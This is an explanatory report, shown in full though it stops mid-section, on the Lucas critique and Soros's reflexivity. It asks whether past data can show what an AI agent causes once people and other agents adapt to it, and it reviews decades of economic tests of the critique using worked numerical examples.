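# The Lucas critique and reflexivity: can past data show what an AI system causes when other agents adapt?

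## What is the claim, and which terms does it need?

The Lucas critique is an argument from macroeconomics about using past data to predict the effects of new policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas objected that his colleagues estimated equations from historical records and then used them to predict what a different policy would do. He argued that people take the existing policy into account when they decide how much to spend, invest or produce, so a different policy changes their decisions, and the old equations no longer describe what they do. Reflexivity is a related idea about beliefs, which the investor George Soros applied to finance. Traders' opinions about a market affect how they trade, and their trading changes the market they hold opinions about.

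Suppose a bank has guarded its vault for fifty years and has never been robbed, though its spending on guards rose in some years and fell in others. In the bank's records, the spending seems to make no difference. A manager who acted on that pattern would dismiss the guards to save their wages. But robbers had stayed away because of the guards, and once they heard the guards were gone, they would no longer have that reason to stay away. The records were accurate, but they only covered how robbers behave when the vault is guarded, so the manager could not use them to predict what robbers would do without guards.

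The same reasoning may apply to AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf. When an agent trades, negotiates or handles requests, the people, firms and other AI agents it deals with may change what they do in response. Data on its past effects come from the rules in force at the time, and the claim is that such data alone cannot support a conclusion about the agent's effects that holds regardless of the rules. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) defend a strong version in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They argue that the harder an AI system exploits regularities in historical data, the faster others adapt and make those regularities obsolete. Their position paper relies on definitions, imagined scenarios and earlier studies, so it makes the claim precise but does not settle how large the problem is.

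### The vocabulary of cause and rule

Two quantities correlate when they tend to move together. Ski resort revenue and household heating bills both rise every winter, but neither causes the other to rise. A causal effect is the difference that one thing makes while everything else stays fixed. For example, turning the thermostat up by two degrees raises the heating bill. Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, writes the effect for a single person or firm ω as Y(s, ω) − Y(s′, ω), where Y is the outcome and s and s′ are the two conditions being compared. In the thermostat example, the effect is a household's January bill at 21 degrees minus its bill for the same January at 19 degrees.

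Only one of those two Januaries happened. The other is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if some stated thing had been different. An analyst cannot observe a counterfactual and has to find a substitute for it, such as a group of similar households, a randomised experiment, or a theory of how heating works. A randomised experiment supplies a good substitute for the average of many households, but it reveals only one of the possible outcomes for any single household. This limit matters when the question is who or what caused one particular event.

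In this report, a rule is a standing procedure for deciding how to act in each situation. A central bank follows a rule if it raises interest rates by half a point whenever inflation passes 3%, whereas a one-time increase is a single action. Lucas proposed that economists treat a policy as a rule, because people's plans depend on what they expect the authorities to do next.

Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, explains the point with American football, where a team has four attempts, or downs, to advance the ball ten yards. A team still far from its opponent's end on the last down usually kicks the ball away, or punts. Sargent imagines a season in which Houston punts in that situation 100% of the time one week, 93% the next and 100% again the week after. Anyone could use this record to predict next Sunday's punts without understanding the game.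 But if the league gave teams six downs, Houston would stop punting on the fourth, and the record, however long, would not help predict what it would do instead.

A dataset's regime is the set of rules in force when the data were gathered. All of Sargent's data come from the four-down regime. Heckman's formal definition of a policy regime includes two rules, one by which an authority assigns incentives or constraints and one by which people choose in response. In football, the first is the league's rule of four downs and the second is Houston's habit of punting on the last of them. Changing to six downs alters the league's rule, and Houston's rule changes in response.

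"Houston punts on fourth down" is a reduced-form relationship, a statistical pattern between observed quantities that an analyst estimates without modelling the decisions behind it. A structural parameter is a quantity, such as a preference or a cost, that the analyst assumes will stay the same when the regime changes. The distance Houston's punter can kick and the team's desire to win are fair candidates. With these and an understanding of the game, one could work out when a team with six downs would punt. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026), which tests prediction methods on the kind of simulated economy that central banks use (DSGE stands for dynamic stochastic general equilibrium), makes the same distinction. It assumes that preferences and technology stay the same when the policy rule changes. Such assumptions can be wrong. After ten years of six-down football, clubs might no longer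 pay for good punters, and the kicking distance would change too.

A policy-invariant claim is a claim about cause and effect that remains true when the rules change. Heckman's version requires that a person's outcome depend only on the treatment they end up with, however they came to have it. This excludes social interactions, contagion and effects that work through the wider market. Heckman calls part of this requirement a strong assumption and points to evidence against it. The requirement is a problem for studying AI agents because it excludes the reactions of others, which are the subject of this report.

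These distinctions are easy to lose because the same number can stand for any of them. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) follows one such number, the slope of the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment or other slack in the economy. An economist who reports the slope may mean that a line fits the sample, that a past intervention moved inflation and slack in that ratio, that the value is correct if a certain model is correct, or that the value reflects how firms set prices and would stay the same if the central bank changed its rule. A fifth kind of report gives a range instead of a single value. Judging an untried policy requires the fourth kind of slope, one that is policy-invariant. According to Vansteenberghe, seventy years of estimates have supported only one of the other claims or something weaker, and data from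 a single regime cannot establish that a value is policy-invariant.

### What an AI agent is and how its behaviour changes

An AI agent is a program built around a trained model, now usually a language model. It takes in information, chooses actions such as sending a message or placing an order, and acts again in light of the results, with little or no human approval of each step. The model consists of numbers, called weights, that its developer sets during training. The agent is the model together with its instructions, its memory and the tools it can use, and the operator is the person or firm that runs it. For example, a shop might use an AI agent to decide on customers' refund requests, and that agent's behaviour can change in four ways.

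1. Its context or memory changes. Context is the text that the model receives when it acts, including any notes from earlier sessions. If those notes show that a customer has already claimed three refunds this month, the agent may ask for a photograph of the goods where it would otherwise have paid.
2. The operator edits its instructions. The shop adds one line excluding worn shoes, and from that minute the agent treats every customer differently.
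3. The developer or operator retrains the model, adjusting its weights on new data. Retraining can alter behaviour in situations that nobody had in mind when choosing the data.
4. The operator replaces the model with another one. The name, the instructions and the job stay as they were, but a different decision-maker now reads the instructions, much as a new clerk might read the old clerk's manual.

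Adding a line of text to the prompts of language-model agents can have a large effect on how the whole population behaves, even though the agents' weights stay the same. *EconAI* (2026) describes a simulated economy whose households are such agents. The experimenters added one event to every agent's prompt, the declaration of a national emergency in the United States in March 2020, and left every other parameter alone. Simulated unemployment jumped, and through 2021 it stayed above its level in a comparison run without the added text. The agents' written reasoning showed households moving towards precautionary saving. The result is weak evidence about real households, because a language model may have been trained on accounts of 2020 and be reproducing them.

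Whether such a shift counts as a change of rule depends on how fully one describes the rule. If the refund agent always asks for a photograph after three claims, its full rule is the same before and after the third claim, and only the situation has changed. Someone who knew the full rule could have predicted the request, but an observer who had only counted approvals and refusals would see a stable pattern break for no apparent reason. Editing the agent's instructions, retraining it or replacing it is different, because each can change the full rule.

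An adaptive agent is a person, firm or AI system that changes how it acts when its surroundings or the behaviour of others change. *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design* (2025) sorts simulations into four combinations, by whether the agents adapt and whether the policy adapts. In the shop's case both adapt, because customers learn what the refund agent will accept and the shop revises the agent's instructions as its losses come in. The two sides can adapt at different speeds. Trivedi and colleagues note that a policy change that might take an organisation months can take days with AI, while skills, habits and laws take weeks to years to change. A year of data on an AI agent's work may therefore cover several regimes.

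### Three kinds of attribution claim

An attribution claim is a statement that a given AI system caused an outcome, or a share of it. Such claims take three forms that sound alike but need different evidence. Suppose the shop's agent pays every refund request under $20 without question, and customers do not know this.

- (a) This system caused that past outcome. "The agent's leniency caused the loss we made in March."
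- (b) This system has such an effect under present rules. "With the limit at $20 and customers unaware of it, using the agent in place of clerks adds 2% to our refund costs."
- (c) This system would have such an effect under different rules. "If we raised the limit to $50 and published it, the agent would add 4%."

The shop could test statement (b) well by sending a random half of its requests to the agent and the other half to clerks, then comparing the costs. Even a precise result might be useless for statement (c), because customers who have read about a $50 limit will make claims that no customer made during the trial, and some will split a $90 claim in two. Statement (a) is difficult for a different reason. It concerns the cause of a loss that has already happened, while a trial measures the average effect of a given cause. Heckman, borrowing from the statistician Paul Holland, separates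 the "effects of causes" from the "causes of effects".

Heckman also sorts policy questions into three classes: evaluating past interventions, applying the results to another environment, and forecasting the effects of untried interventions. These classes match (a), (b) and (c) only loosely. A study of past interventions usually gives an average, so it supports (b) while conditions hold, but supports (a) only with a further argument about the single case. Claims of type (c) mostly concern untried interventions.

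Lucas aimed the classic argument at (c). He wrote that his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, and he praised the forecasters' record. But he thought the conclusion was fundamental for comparing one policy rule with another, and he held that the models' comparisons were invalid however well the models had forecast. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because his objection was that a change of policy changes the true equations, so even perfect estimates of the old ones would not hold afterwards.

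Researchers disagree about how far the argument applies to (b), partly because it is unclear when a departure from the present rules amounts to new rules. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026), a study of how to choose policy from estimated responses to past surprises, allows that those responses stop holding once people notice that the surprises have become systematic. It also cites an argument from Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that sufficiently modest departures may go unnoticed for a long time. On that view, the shop could move its limit from $20 to $22 and still rely on its old data. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the arrival of an AI system is enough to make others adapt, even if nobody deliberately changes a rule, so data from before its arrival are misleading from the start. If they are right, a claim of type (b) has to rest on data gathered with the agent already at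 work. Even then, a small trial may not be enough, because customers may behave differently once all of them deal with the agent and can compare experiences.

Claims of type (a) seem safer because the March loss occurred under rules that were then in force and that no one proposes to change, but they still depend on a counterfactual. Saying that the agent caused the loss means that the loss would have been smaller without it, and customers would then have been dealing with clerks, whom they might have treated differently. One reply is to consider a smaller change, in which the agent refuses one claim it actually paid and everyone's expectations stay the same. Data from the period may well be enough for that comparison. They are much less likely to be enough for a comparison with a March in which the shop had never used the agent, because the customers, too, would have been following different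 rules.

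## How does the Lucas critique work, and has economic data borne it out?

Lucas wrote his 1976 paper during a dispute between two groups of economists who had until then seemed to support each other. One group built large forecasting models, which describe a national economy with many estimated equations. In these models, a government could apparently get permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. The other group, led by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, held that a permanent rise in inflation does not change average unemployment, a claim known as the natural rate hypothesis. Economists had tested the hypothesis by simulating permanent inflation in most of the major models, and every result went against it. Lucas argued that these simulations had no bearing on whether the hypothesis was true.

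### From a list of actions to a rule

The forecasters' method started from an equation for how the economy moves from one period to the next, which Lucas writes as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy in a given period, such as its output, prices and employment. The x are influences from outside the model, such as tax rates or government spending. Random shocks are represented by ε, and θ is a list of fixed numbers, such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. The economist chooses the form of F partly from theory and estimates θ from past records. To judge a policy, the economist writes down a sequence of future values of x, say a tax rate of 20% for three years and 25% afterwards, and uses the equation to project y. The economist can choose any sequence, and θ stays the same for all of them.

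Lucas first pointed out that practising forecasters did not behave as if θ were fixed. They ignored the annual data from 1929 to 1946, although more data should improve the estimate of a fixed number. They re-estimated their equations often, and when recent forecasts had all missed in the same direction, they adjusted the equation to compensate. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed a model that fits these habits, in which θ takes a small random step every period. Forecasters who keep updating their estimate of θ can predict the next quarter well, because θ has had little time to move. But over twenty years the steps add up, and uncertainty about a policy's effects grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. Lucas could therefore admire the short-run forecasts and still deny that they supported the long-run simulations.

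He then explained why θ would change with policy. The equations in F summarise what households and firms decide, and most of those decisions depend on what they expect to happen. A household deciding how much to spend this year needs some view of its later income and taxes. An economist who keeps θ the same under every policy assumes that people's views of the future stay the same even when the policy changes that future. Lucas thought this an extreme assumption. He also thought that people could not form a sensible plan against an "arbitrary" sequence of x, since such a sequence gives them no basis for expectations.

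He therefore replaced the sequence with a rule:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)).

The symbol λ stands for the numbers that define the rule, and η for random departures from it. A central bank might raise its interest rate by one and a half points for every point of inflation above 2%, and λ would then contain the 1.5 and the 2. A new policy is a new λ, and the rest of the economy follows

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t)).

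The only change from the first equation is that θ has become θ(λ). A new rule now changes both the values of x and the behaviour that θ summarises, but the forecasters' method allowed only for the change in x. Data from a single regime show θ(λ) at only one value of λ.

### A Phillips curve that holds until someone uses it

Suppose that output departs from its normal level only when inflation surprises people:

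output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in percentage points. Lucas derives an equation of this form from the position of sellers who see the price of their own product rise but cannot see at once what is happening to prices in general. If buyers want more of the product, it pays to produce more. If all prices are rising together, it does not. Sellers who cannot tell the two apart attribute the rise partly to each, so they produce somewhat more whenever prices in general rise faster than they expected.

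For decades the central bank has kept inflation at 2% on average, with ups and downs that nobody can foresee, so people expect 2% every year. In a year of 3% inflation output is half a point above normal, and in a year of 1% it is half a point below. An economist who fits a line through these years finds

output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1.

The −1 comes from the expected 2%, multiplied by 0.5. The economist can't tell this from a constant, because expectations never changed during the period.

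Now the government asks what would happen if inflation averaged 6%. The economist puts 6 into the equation and forecasts an output gap of 2, a permanent gain of two points. The table shows what happens if the central bank moves to 6% inflation without announcing it.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Forecast from the old equation | Actual output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical year under the old rule | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
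| First year of the move | 6 | 2 | +2 | +2 |
| Second year, people partly convinced | 6 | 5 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Typical later year | 6 | 6 | +2 | 0 |
| Later year of unusually low inflation | 4 | 6 | +1 | −1 |

In the first year the forecast is exactly right, and the government might well conclude that it can use the economist's finding. Lucas thought that the estimated curves had done the same in the inflation of his own day, roughly forecasting its first phase and then missing the adverse shift that followed. In the last row, inflation of 4% brings a slump, although under the old rule it would have come with a boom. If the central bank had announced the new rule and people had believed it, there would have been no good first year either.

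A line fitted to data from the new regime would again have a slope of 0.5, but its constant would be −3 instead of −1. In this example λ is the average rate of inflation, and the part of θ that depends on it is the constant, which equals −0.5 × λ. With another hundred years of data from the old regime, the economist would have estimated the constant of −1 more precisely and forecast the two points with more confidence.

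The slope would also change if the central bank made inflation more erratic. In Lucas's model, the slope depends on how much individual prices vary relative to each other, compared with how much the general price level surprises people. Suppose the slope is 0.5 because the two variances are equal, which leads sellers to attribute half of any unexpected price rise to demand for their own product. If the variance of surprises in the general price level triples, sellers attribute only a quarter of the rise to their own product, and the slope falls to 0.25. Lucas had used this implication in an earlier comparison of countries.

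The example also shows why the simulations could not test the natural rate hypothesis. Suppose inflation is persistent, so people expect this year's inflation to be half of last year's plus a constant. The fitted equation for output then has a coefficient of 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.25 on last year's. Economists of the time would add the two and report a long-run gain of 0.25 points of output for every point of inflation. But the −0.25 arises only because people use last year's inflation to forecast this year's. If the central bank permanently raises average inflation and people understand it, the gain is zero regardless of that sum.

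Lucas proposed estimating the function θ(λ) itself. An economist with records from several regimes might find a constant of −1 where inflation averaged 2%, −1.5 where it averaged 3% and −2 where it averaged 4%, and could extrapolate to −3 for 6%. He thought this had some hope of working when the authorities discuss a change of rule openly and people understand it. When the authorities act without an announced pattern, people learn the new rule slowly and in their own way, and he did not think anyone could predict the middle rows of the table. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

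### Spending and investment

The Phillips curve was the last of Lucas's three examples, and the first was household spending. Friedman had proposed that households spend a steady fraction of the income they expect over the long run. John Muth showed when it makes sense for them to estimate that income from a weighted average of past incomes, with recent years counting most. Under those conditions, an equation relating spending to past incomes will fit very well.

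Suppose the government announces a permanent supplement of $1,000 a year to a household that spends 90% of its long-run income. The household knows the money is permanent, so it spends $900 more in the first year. The fitted equation treats the supplement like any other rise in income, which might be gone next year. With plausible weights, it forecasts about $390 of extra spending in the first year, $590 in the second and $720 in the third. This error fades over time, but Lucas showed that it need not fade if the supplement grows every year. He also gave a subtler case in which the government adds a random amount, zero on average, to people's incomes. Average spending doesn't change, but the latest year's income becomes a worse guide to future income, so households give it less weight. The old equation still uses the old weights, so its forecast of how much spending will fluctuate stays wrong.

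Lucas's second example was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments mostly use the credit to fight recessions, and they want firms to see it as temporary so that they buy sooner. With Lucas's figures of 14% interest and 15% depreciation, and ignoring the tax on profits, a firm that buys a $100 machine and sells it a year later for $85 also loses $14 in interest, so the year costs $29. A permanent 10% credit lowers both the purchase price and the resale price, which cuts the year's cost by $2.90 to $26.10.

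If the credit is instead off for five years on average and then on for one, a firm that buys while it is on pays $90 and expects to sell at the full $85, so the year costs $17.60. In a year when the credit is off, there is a one in five chance that it will return the next year and lower the resale price, so the expected cost is $30.70. The credit therefore saves $13.10, about 4.5 times the saving from a permanent credit. Lucas found the same ratio for the effect on how much equipment firms want. If the credit were on every other year, the ratio would be about 7. These figures assume that firms adjust within a year. Lucas expected a more realistic delay to make them smaller, but he still thought the stimulus might well be several times Hall and Jorgenson's estimate.

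### Who had thought of it before

Lucas claimed little originality. He found most of the argument in Friedman, Muth and, earlier still, Frank Knight, and added that founders of econometrics, including Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, had anticipated his objections. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Norwegian economists Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo had already used the term autonomy for how well a relationship survives change. Haavelmo gave the example of a car on a flat, dry road. A driver can measure very exactly how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle, but the relationship has little autonomy because it stops holding as soon as someone changes the engine or the road. Marschak argued in 1953 that how much a decision-maker needs to know about the structure behind the data depends on which changes are in prospect. Leonid Hurwicz added in 1962 that nobody can call a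 relationship structural without saying which changes it is supposed to survive. Goodhart's law, from the 1970s, is a related maxim about statistical regularities that collapse when authorities use them for control.

Lucas added a particular reason for the failure. In Haavelmo's example someone changes the car, whereas in Lucas's the change of policy itself gives people a reason to change their decisions. An economist who uses an equation to recommend a new policy is therefore proposing the very thing that may make the equation fail. The argument establishes that policy (λ) influences the equation's parameters (θ), but not by how much. The change in θ might be too small to matter, and economists have spent decades trying to find out whether it is.

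### Searching for the effect

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, made the first systematic search for evidence on the critique. They classified every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper by its type, the context of the citation and any evidence it gave on the critique, and found virtually no evidence in favour. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, reached a similar result. Some of the pooled studies seemed to support Lucas, but the support disappeared after the analysts discounted models whose specification they found questionable, so the result depends on that judgement.

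Estrella and Fuhrer, two Federal Reserve economists, conclude from the same citation survey that careful formal tests of the critique are difficult to find, so the absence of evidence counts for less. Ericsson and Irons, however, also tested the critique on the demand for money in the United Kingdom. They concluded that it failed there, and they report that numerous other studies had refuted it for other relationships.

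Their test looks for a property called super exogeneity. A money-demand equation, which relates the money people hold to quantities such as prices, income and interest rates, has this property if, among other things, its coefficients stay the same when the process that generates those quantities changes. The tester first looks for a break in that process, such as a date after which inflation behaves differently, and then checks whether the equation also breaks. If the process changed and the equation did not, then people's behaviour, as the equation describes it, did not depend on the process, and the critique does not apply to that equation. In the Phillips curve example, the test would support Lucas, because the constant in the output equation moves from −1 to −3 when average inflation rises from 2% to 6%.

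The economist Farmer accepted another rejection of the critique, by the econometricians Carlo Favero and David Hendry, and sought a theory to explain it. He suggested that an economy may have several possible paths, each consistent with people's expectations, and he worked out a class of rules people could use to form expectations in such an economy. If he is right, an equation can stay stable through a change of policy for reasons other than shortsightedness.

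A more mundane explanation is that the test misses changes that did occur. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked this in a real-business-cycle model, an artificial economy in which households and firms plan ahead and productivity shocks drive the ups and downs. Lindé first confirmed that the critique mattered in this economy, then examined whether the super-exogeneity test could detect it. The test could not do so in samples as small as economists usually have.

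The Phillips curve example can reproduce this difficulty. Suppose the central bank raises average inflation from 2% to 2.5%, which moves the constant from −1 to −1.25. Suppose also that other shocks typically push output up or down by two points a year, and that the economist has forty years of data from each regime and even knows the slope. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the shift in about 9% of such histories. If inflation rose from 2% to 6% instead, the test would detect the shift almost every time. A failure to find a break may therefore mean that behaviour did not change, or that it changed too little to detect given the noise in the data.

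### How large was the change in practice?

According to several studies, the Federal Reserve has reacted more strongly to inflation since about 1980. The Lucas critique implies that equations forecasting output and inflation only from their own past should have broken down at that point, but in many tests they did not. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) examined whether both findings could be true.

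Rudebusch built artificial economies in which the Lucas critique holds by construction. In each, output and inflation depend partly on people's expectations, which take full account of the central bank's interest-rate rule. He took the rules from published estimates. In one pair, the central bank raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation between 1960 and 1979, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997. He generated 120 quarters of data under an early rule and 120 more under a late one. He then fitted an equation without expectations, of the kind Lucas had warned against, and applied the Chow test, which compares the fit of one set of coefficients for the whole period with the fit of a separate set for each half. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules.

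The test was set to give a false alarm 5% of the time. When the rule really did change, it typically signalled a break in 6% of samples, and in about 16% at most. These results came under conditions that favoured detection, since Rudebusch gave the test the exact date of the change and assumed that people in the artificial economies recognised the new rule at once and believed in it. He also compared the coefficients directly and found that the differences between regimes were small in economic terms, so noisy data alone did not explain the poor detection rate. In the economy where it varied most, one common measure of how long inflation persists ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 across six rules. The exception came when he roughly doubled the sensitivity of spending to interest rates, to a value he considered fairly extreme, and the detection rate rose as high as 45%.

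Two of Rudebusch's choices limit what his result can show. First, he generated and fitted his data without constants. He notes that a lower inflation target would shift the constants and calls this an obvious case of the Lucas critique, but leaves it out. The constant is what moves in the Phillips curve example, so his finding concerns only the other coefficients. Second, he replaced the early rules. If the interest rate rises by less than inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms as inflation goes up, and inflation in his models has no stable course. He therefore raised the early rules' response to inflation to 1.1 and the later response in proportion.

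Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, kept the central bank's weak early response to inflation, which they set at 0.4. In their artificial economy, several paths of inflation are then consistent with people's expectations, and the economy becomes more volatile. When the central bank moves to the stronger rule, the coefficients of the forecasting equation change and its random errors shrink, as the errors in American data also did. The usual tests assume that the errors are equally large before and after the break, and Lubik and Surico found that these tests often miss a real change in the coefficients when this is false. After correcting for this, they found the critique at work in both the artificial data and the American record.

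Both studies found that standard tests seldom detect the change. Rudebusch concluded that there was little to detect, while Lubik and Surico concluded that the tests were faulty. Rudebusch had also argued against Lindé that real-business-cycle models of that type reproduce the movements of actual economies badly, and that the meaning of Lindé's money-based policy rules is uncertain for much of the post-war period. The answer therefore depends largely on which artificial economy resembles the real one, which a test on artificial data cannot settle.

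### Models built to survive a change of rule

Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from what they took to be structural parameters, usually preferences and technology, together with rational expectations. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, asked whether these models hold up better when policy changes. They argue that the critique is a testable hypothesis about each model, and that the models built in response to it need testing as much as the ones it targeted. A model of households that plan ahead will also break when policy changes if it misstates what the households want or how they form their expectations.

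They first needed a change of regime, so they estimated how the Federal Reserve set interest rates up to the third quarter of 1979, shortly before it changed its operating procedures under Paul Volcker. When they applied the estimate to later years, the typical error rose from 0.77 to 1.85 percentage points. Formal tests gave conflicting results on whether this was a break, but they accepted that it was, partly because the change in procedures was well known. They then compared equations in which people look ahead with equations that use only past values. The backward-looking equations explained 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% of the variation in output, while the forward-looking ones fitted worse than simply predicting the average. Some forward-looking models were also less stable across changes of policy, the opposite of what one would expect from Lucas's argument.

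This does not vindicate the old method. Estrella and Fuhrer point out that a stability test can reject a model but cannot prove it will stay stable, since a model that held up through past changes may still fail after a new one. Their comparison does undermine the idea that deriving a parameter from a theory of choice makes it structural.

### A rival explanation for broken forecasts

Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, attributes the occasional failures of forecasting models to sudden shifts in averages, such as the normal growth rate of output, and argues that economists have been wrong to blame the problem Lucas described. These shifts may have nothing to do with how people respond to policy. Changes in the coefficients that describe responses do little damage to forecasts, and for the same reason they are hard to detect. In one of his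 simulations, two variables depend on each other's past, and three of the four coefficients change sign halfway through 120 observations while the averages stay the same. Tests that were given the date of the break detected it less than a quarter of the time.

He also doubts that people form expectations as Lucas assumed. They would have to know everything relevant to the future and how each item affects it at each date, including upheavals that nobody can foresee. Sensible people would realize that they cannot know all this and use robust rules of thumb instead, such as expecting the next change to equal the last one. Simple rules like this do well in forecasting competitions. Hendry cites a study in which the Norwegian central bank's model forecast best over a full three years, but a rule of this sort did best most often when the three years were split into separate one-year forecasts.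 Since such rules do not usually change with policy, the equations that contain them need not change either.

The Phillips curve can be adapted to this view. Let people expect whatever inflation was last year. The true relationship is then

output gap = 0.5 × (this year's inflation − last year's inflation),

and it is the same whether inflation averages 2% or 6%. An economist who had estimated it would correctly forecast that a move to 6% adds two points of output for one year and nothing afterwards. But suppose the central bank now raises inflation by one point every year. Output stays half a point above normal for as long as people keep to their rule, and every single year their forecast is one point too low. It is hard to believe that they would go on like this, and Hendry himself allows that "gear changes" of this kind could alter how people forecast. The disagreement with Lucas is then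 about how costly a forecasting habit has to become before people drop it.

The distinction between shifts in averages and changes in responses is also a weaker objection to Lucas than it first appears. In the original example, the change of rule moves the constant but not the slope, which is the kind of shift that Hendry blames for forecast failure. Hendry concedes that policy may induce such shifts. He also warns that a model fitted across an undetected break mixes two regimes. In his simulation, the resulting estimates of how the economy responds to a shock sometimes had the wrong sign. He expects economists to find such mistakes quickly, since most new policies shift averages and so expose the errors, but he grants that this is "cold comfort to the policy maker".

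None of these authors disputes Lucas's reasoning. They disagree about how much the rules changed in a few episodes, mostly American monetary policy around 1980 and the demand for money in Britain, and about whether people in those episodes looked far enough ahead to respond. Rudebusch, whose results are among the most reassuring, warns that an equation which stayed roughly stable through past changes of rule may still be unsuitable for judging a rule outside that experience. In the Phillips curve example, suppose average inflation has always stayed between 1.5% and 2.5% in the recorded data. The constant has moved between −0.75 and −1.25, no test has detected the change, and the economist uses −1. The resulting forecast is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point if the proposal is to aim at 2.2% inflation, but by two points if it is to aim at 6%, even though the equation has fitted past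 data well.

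## What does reflexivity add to the Lucas critique?

In Lucas's argument, an equation fails because someone changes a policy rule and people respond. Reflexivity can make an equation fail even when every rule stays the same, because people's beliefs about a situation change the situation. An economist's published estimate can also have this effect, since people read it and act on it.

### Soros's account

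George Soros presented his theory of reflexivity to general readers in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) and restated it for philosophers of economics in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (2013). He says thinking has two functions. People try to understand their situation, which he calls the cognitive function, and they try to change it to their advantage, which he calls the manipulative or participative function. When people do both at once, their thinking both responds to the situation and changes it, so the facts they are trying to learn depend partly on what they already think.

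He contrasts "It is raining," which is true or false whatever anyone believes, with "I love you," which affects the person who hears it. That person's response may then change the speaker's feelings, and so whether the statement is true.

Soros adds a principle of fallibility. People can know individual facts, but their overall view of a situation is always biased, inconsistent or both, because the world is too complicated to understand without simplifying. He thinks reflexivity depends on this fallibility. The loop between beliefs and facts often corrects itself, as when a disappointed buyer offers less next time. Sometimes it reinforces itself instead, and beliefs and facts move further apart until people can no longer ignore the gap.

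The historian Skidelsky reports in *The World on a String* (2001) that Soros modelled his sequence of boom and bust on the American conglomerates of the 1960s, which grew by buying other companies, often with their own shares. Suppose a conglomerate earns $1m a year and has a million shares, which investors buy at $30 each because they expect fast growth. It buys a dull company that also earns $1m but that investors value at only $10m, and pays with 333,333 new shares. The conglomerate now earns $2m on 1,333,333 shares, so earnings per share have risen from $1 to $1.50, although neither business has improved. Investors expected fast growth and have now seen 50%. If they still pay 30 times earnings, the share price rises to $45, which makes the next purchase cheaper. But to show another 50%, the conglomerate has to buy a company earning $2m, and after that one earning $4m, and it will eventually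 run out of companies to buy.

In Soros's general account, a boom needs a real trend and a misconception about it. Here the trend is the rise in earnings per share, and the misconception is that good management produced it. Few people notice the trend at first. As more do, their buying strengthens it, and if it survives a setback they become more confident. Prices eventually get so far ahead of what the companies can earn that people see the mistake. Many keep taking part for a while even though they no longer believe in the boom, and then the trend reverses and reinforces itself downwards. Busts are usually faster than booms because people who bought with borrowed money have to sell.

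### Where Soros departs from Lucas

In the Phillips curve example, people who live with 6% inflation for long enough come to expect 6%. Rational expectations generalizes this by assuming that forecasts are right on average. Soros considers this an extreme case that real markets seldom reach. Investors in the conglomerate are all wrong in the same direction, so their errors do not cancel out. Each purchase also gives them new evidence that they are right.

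Lucas's function θ(λ) also assigns one pattern of behaviour to each rule. Once people have learned the rule, the pattern in the data should last until the rule changes. If Soros is right, an economy need not settle into any such pattern, and data from a single regime can mislead even about that regime. His example is bank lending to countries such as Brazil in the 1970s. Banks judged borrowers by ratios such as debt to national income, which they took to be objective. But the lending itself improved the ratios, which encouraged more lending. Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve raised American interest rates in 1980, and the bubble burst in 1982. Lucas's argument would explain why the ratios became a poor guide after the Federal Reserve changed course. Soros argues that they were already a poor guide, because they partly measured the banks' own optimism.

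The two also differ on what happens when an economist publishes a result. Lucas warns about a government acting on the old equation. Soros argues that theories about society can change what they describe when people believe them. Engineers who use aerodynamics to build aeroplanes don't change its laws, but people who read an economist's theory may act on it and so change the economy it describes.

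In the Phillips curve example, suppose newspapers report that, according to the economist's equation, higher inflation raises output. The central bank does nothing, and inflation stays at 2%. But readers suspect that the government will be tempted to raise inflation, and they begin to expect 4%. The output gap is then 0.5 × (2 − 4) = −1, a slump, although the equation forecasts 0. Publishing the equation has made it wrong, even though the policy rule did not change. The readers' forecasts are also wrong, so this could not last under rational expectations.

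### Can a public forecast still come true?

If a forecast changes the outcome, the forecaster can revise the forecast to allow for the change, but the revised forecast changes the outcome again. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were therefore generally impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a correct public forecast can exist, and Herbert Simon proved the same for election polls that year.

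Suppose a candidate will win 60% of the vote if the published forecast is 50%. Each point above that makes some supporters stay at home and costs the candidate half a point, so

vote share = 60 − 0.5 × (forecast − 50).

If the pollster publishes a forecast of 60, the candidate gets 55, and if the pollster revises the forecast to 55, the candidate gets 57.5. A forecast F comes true when it equals the vote share, so F = 85 − 0.5F, which gives F = 85/1.5, or about 56.7.

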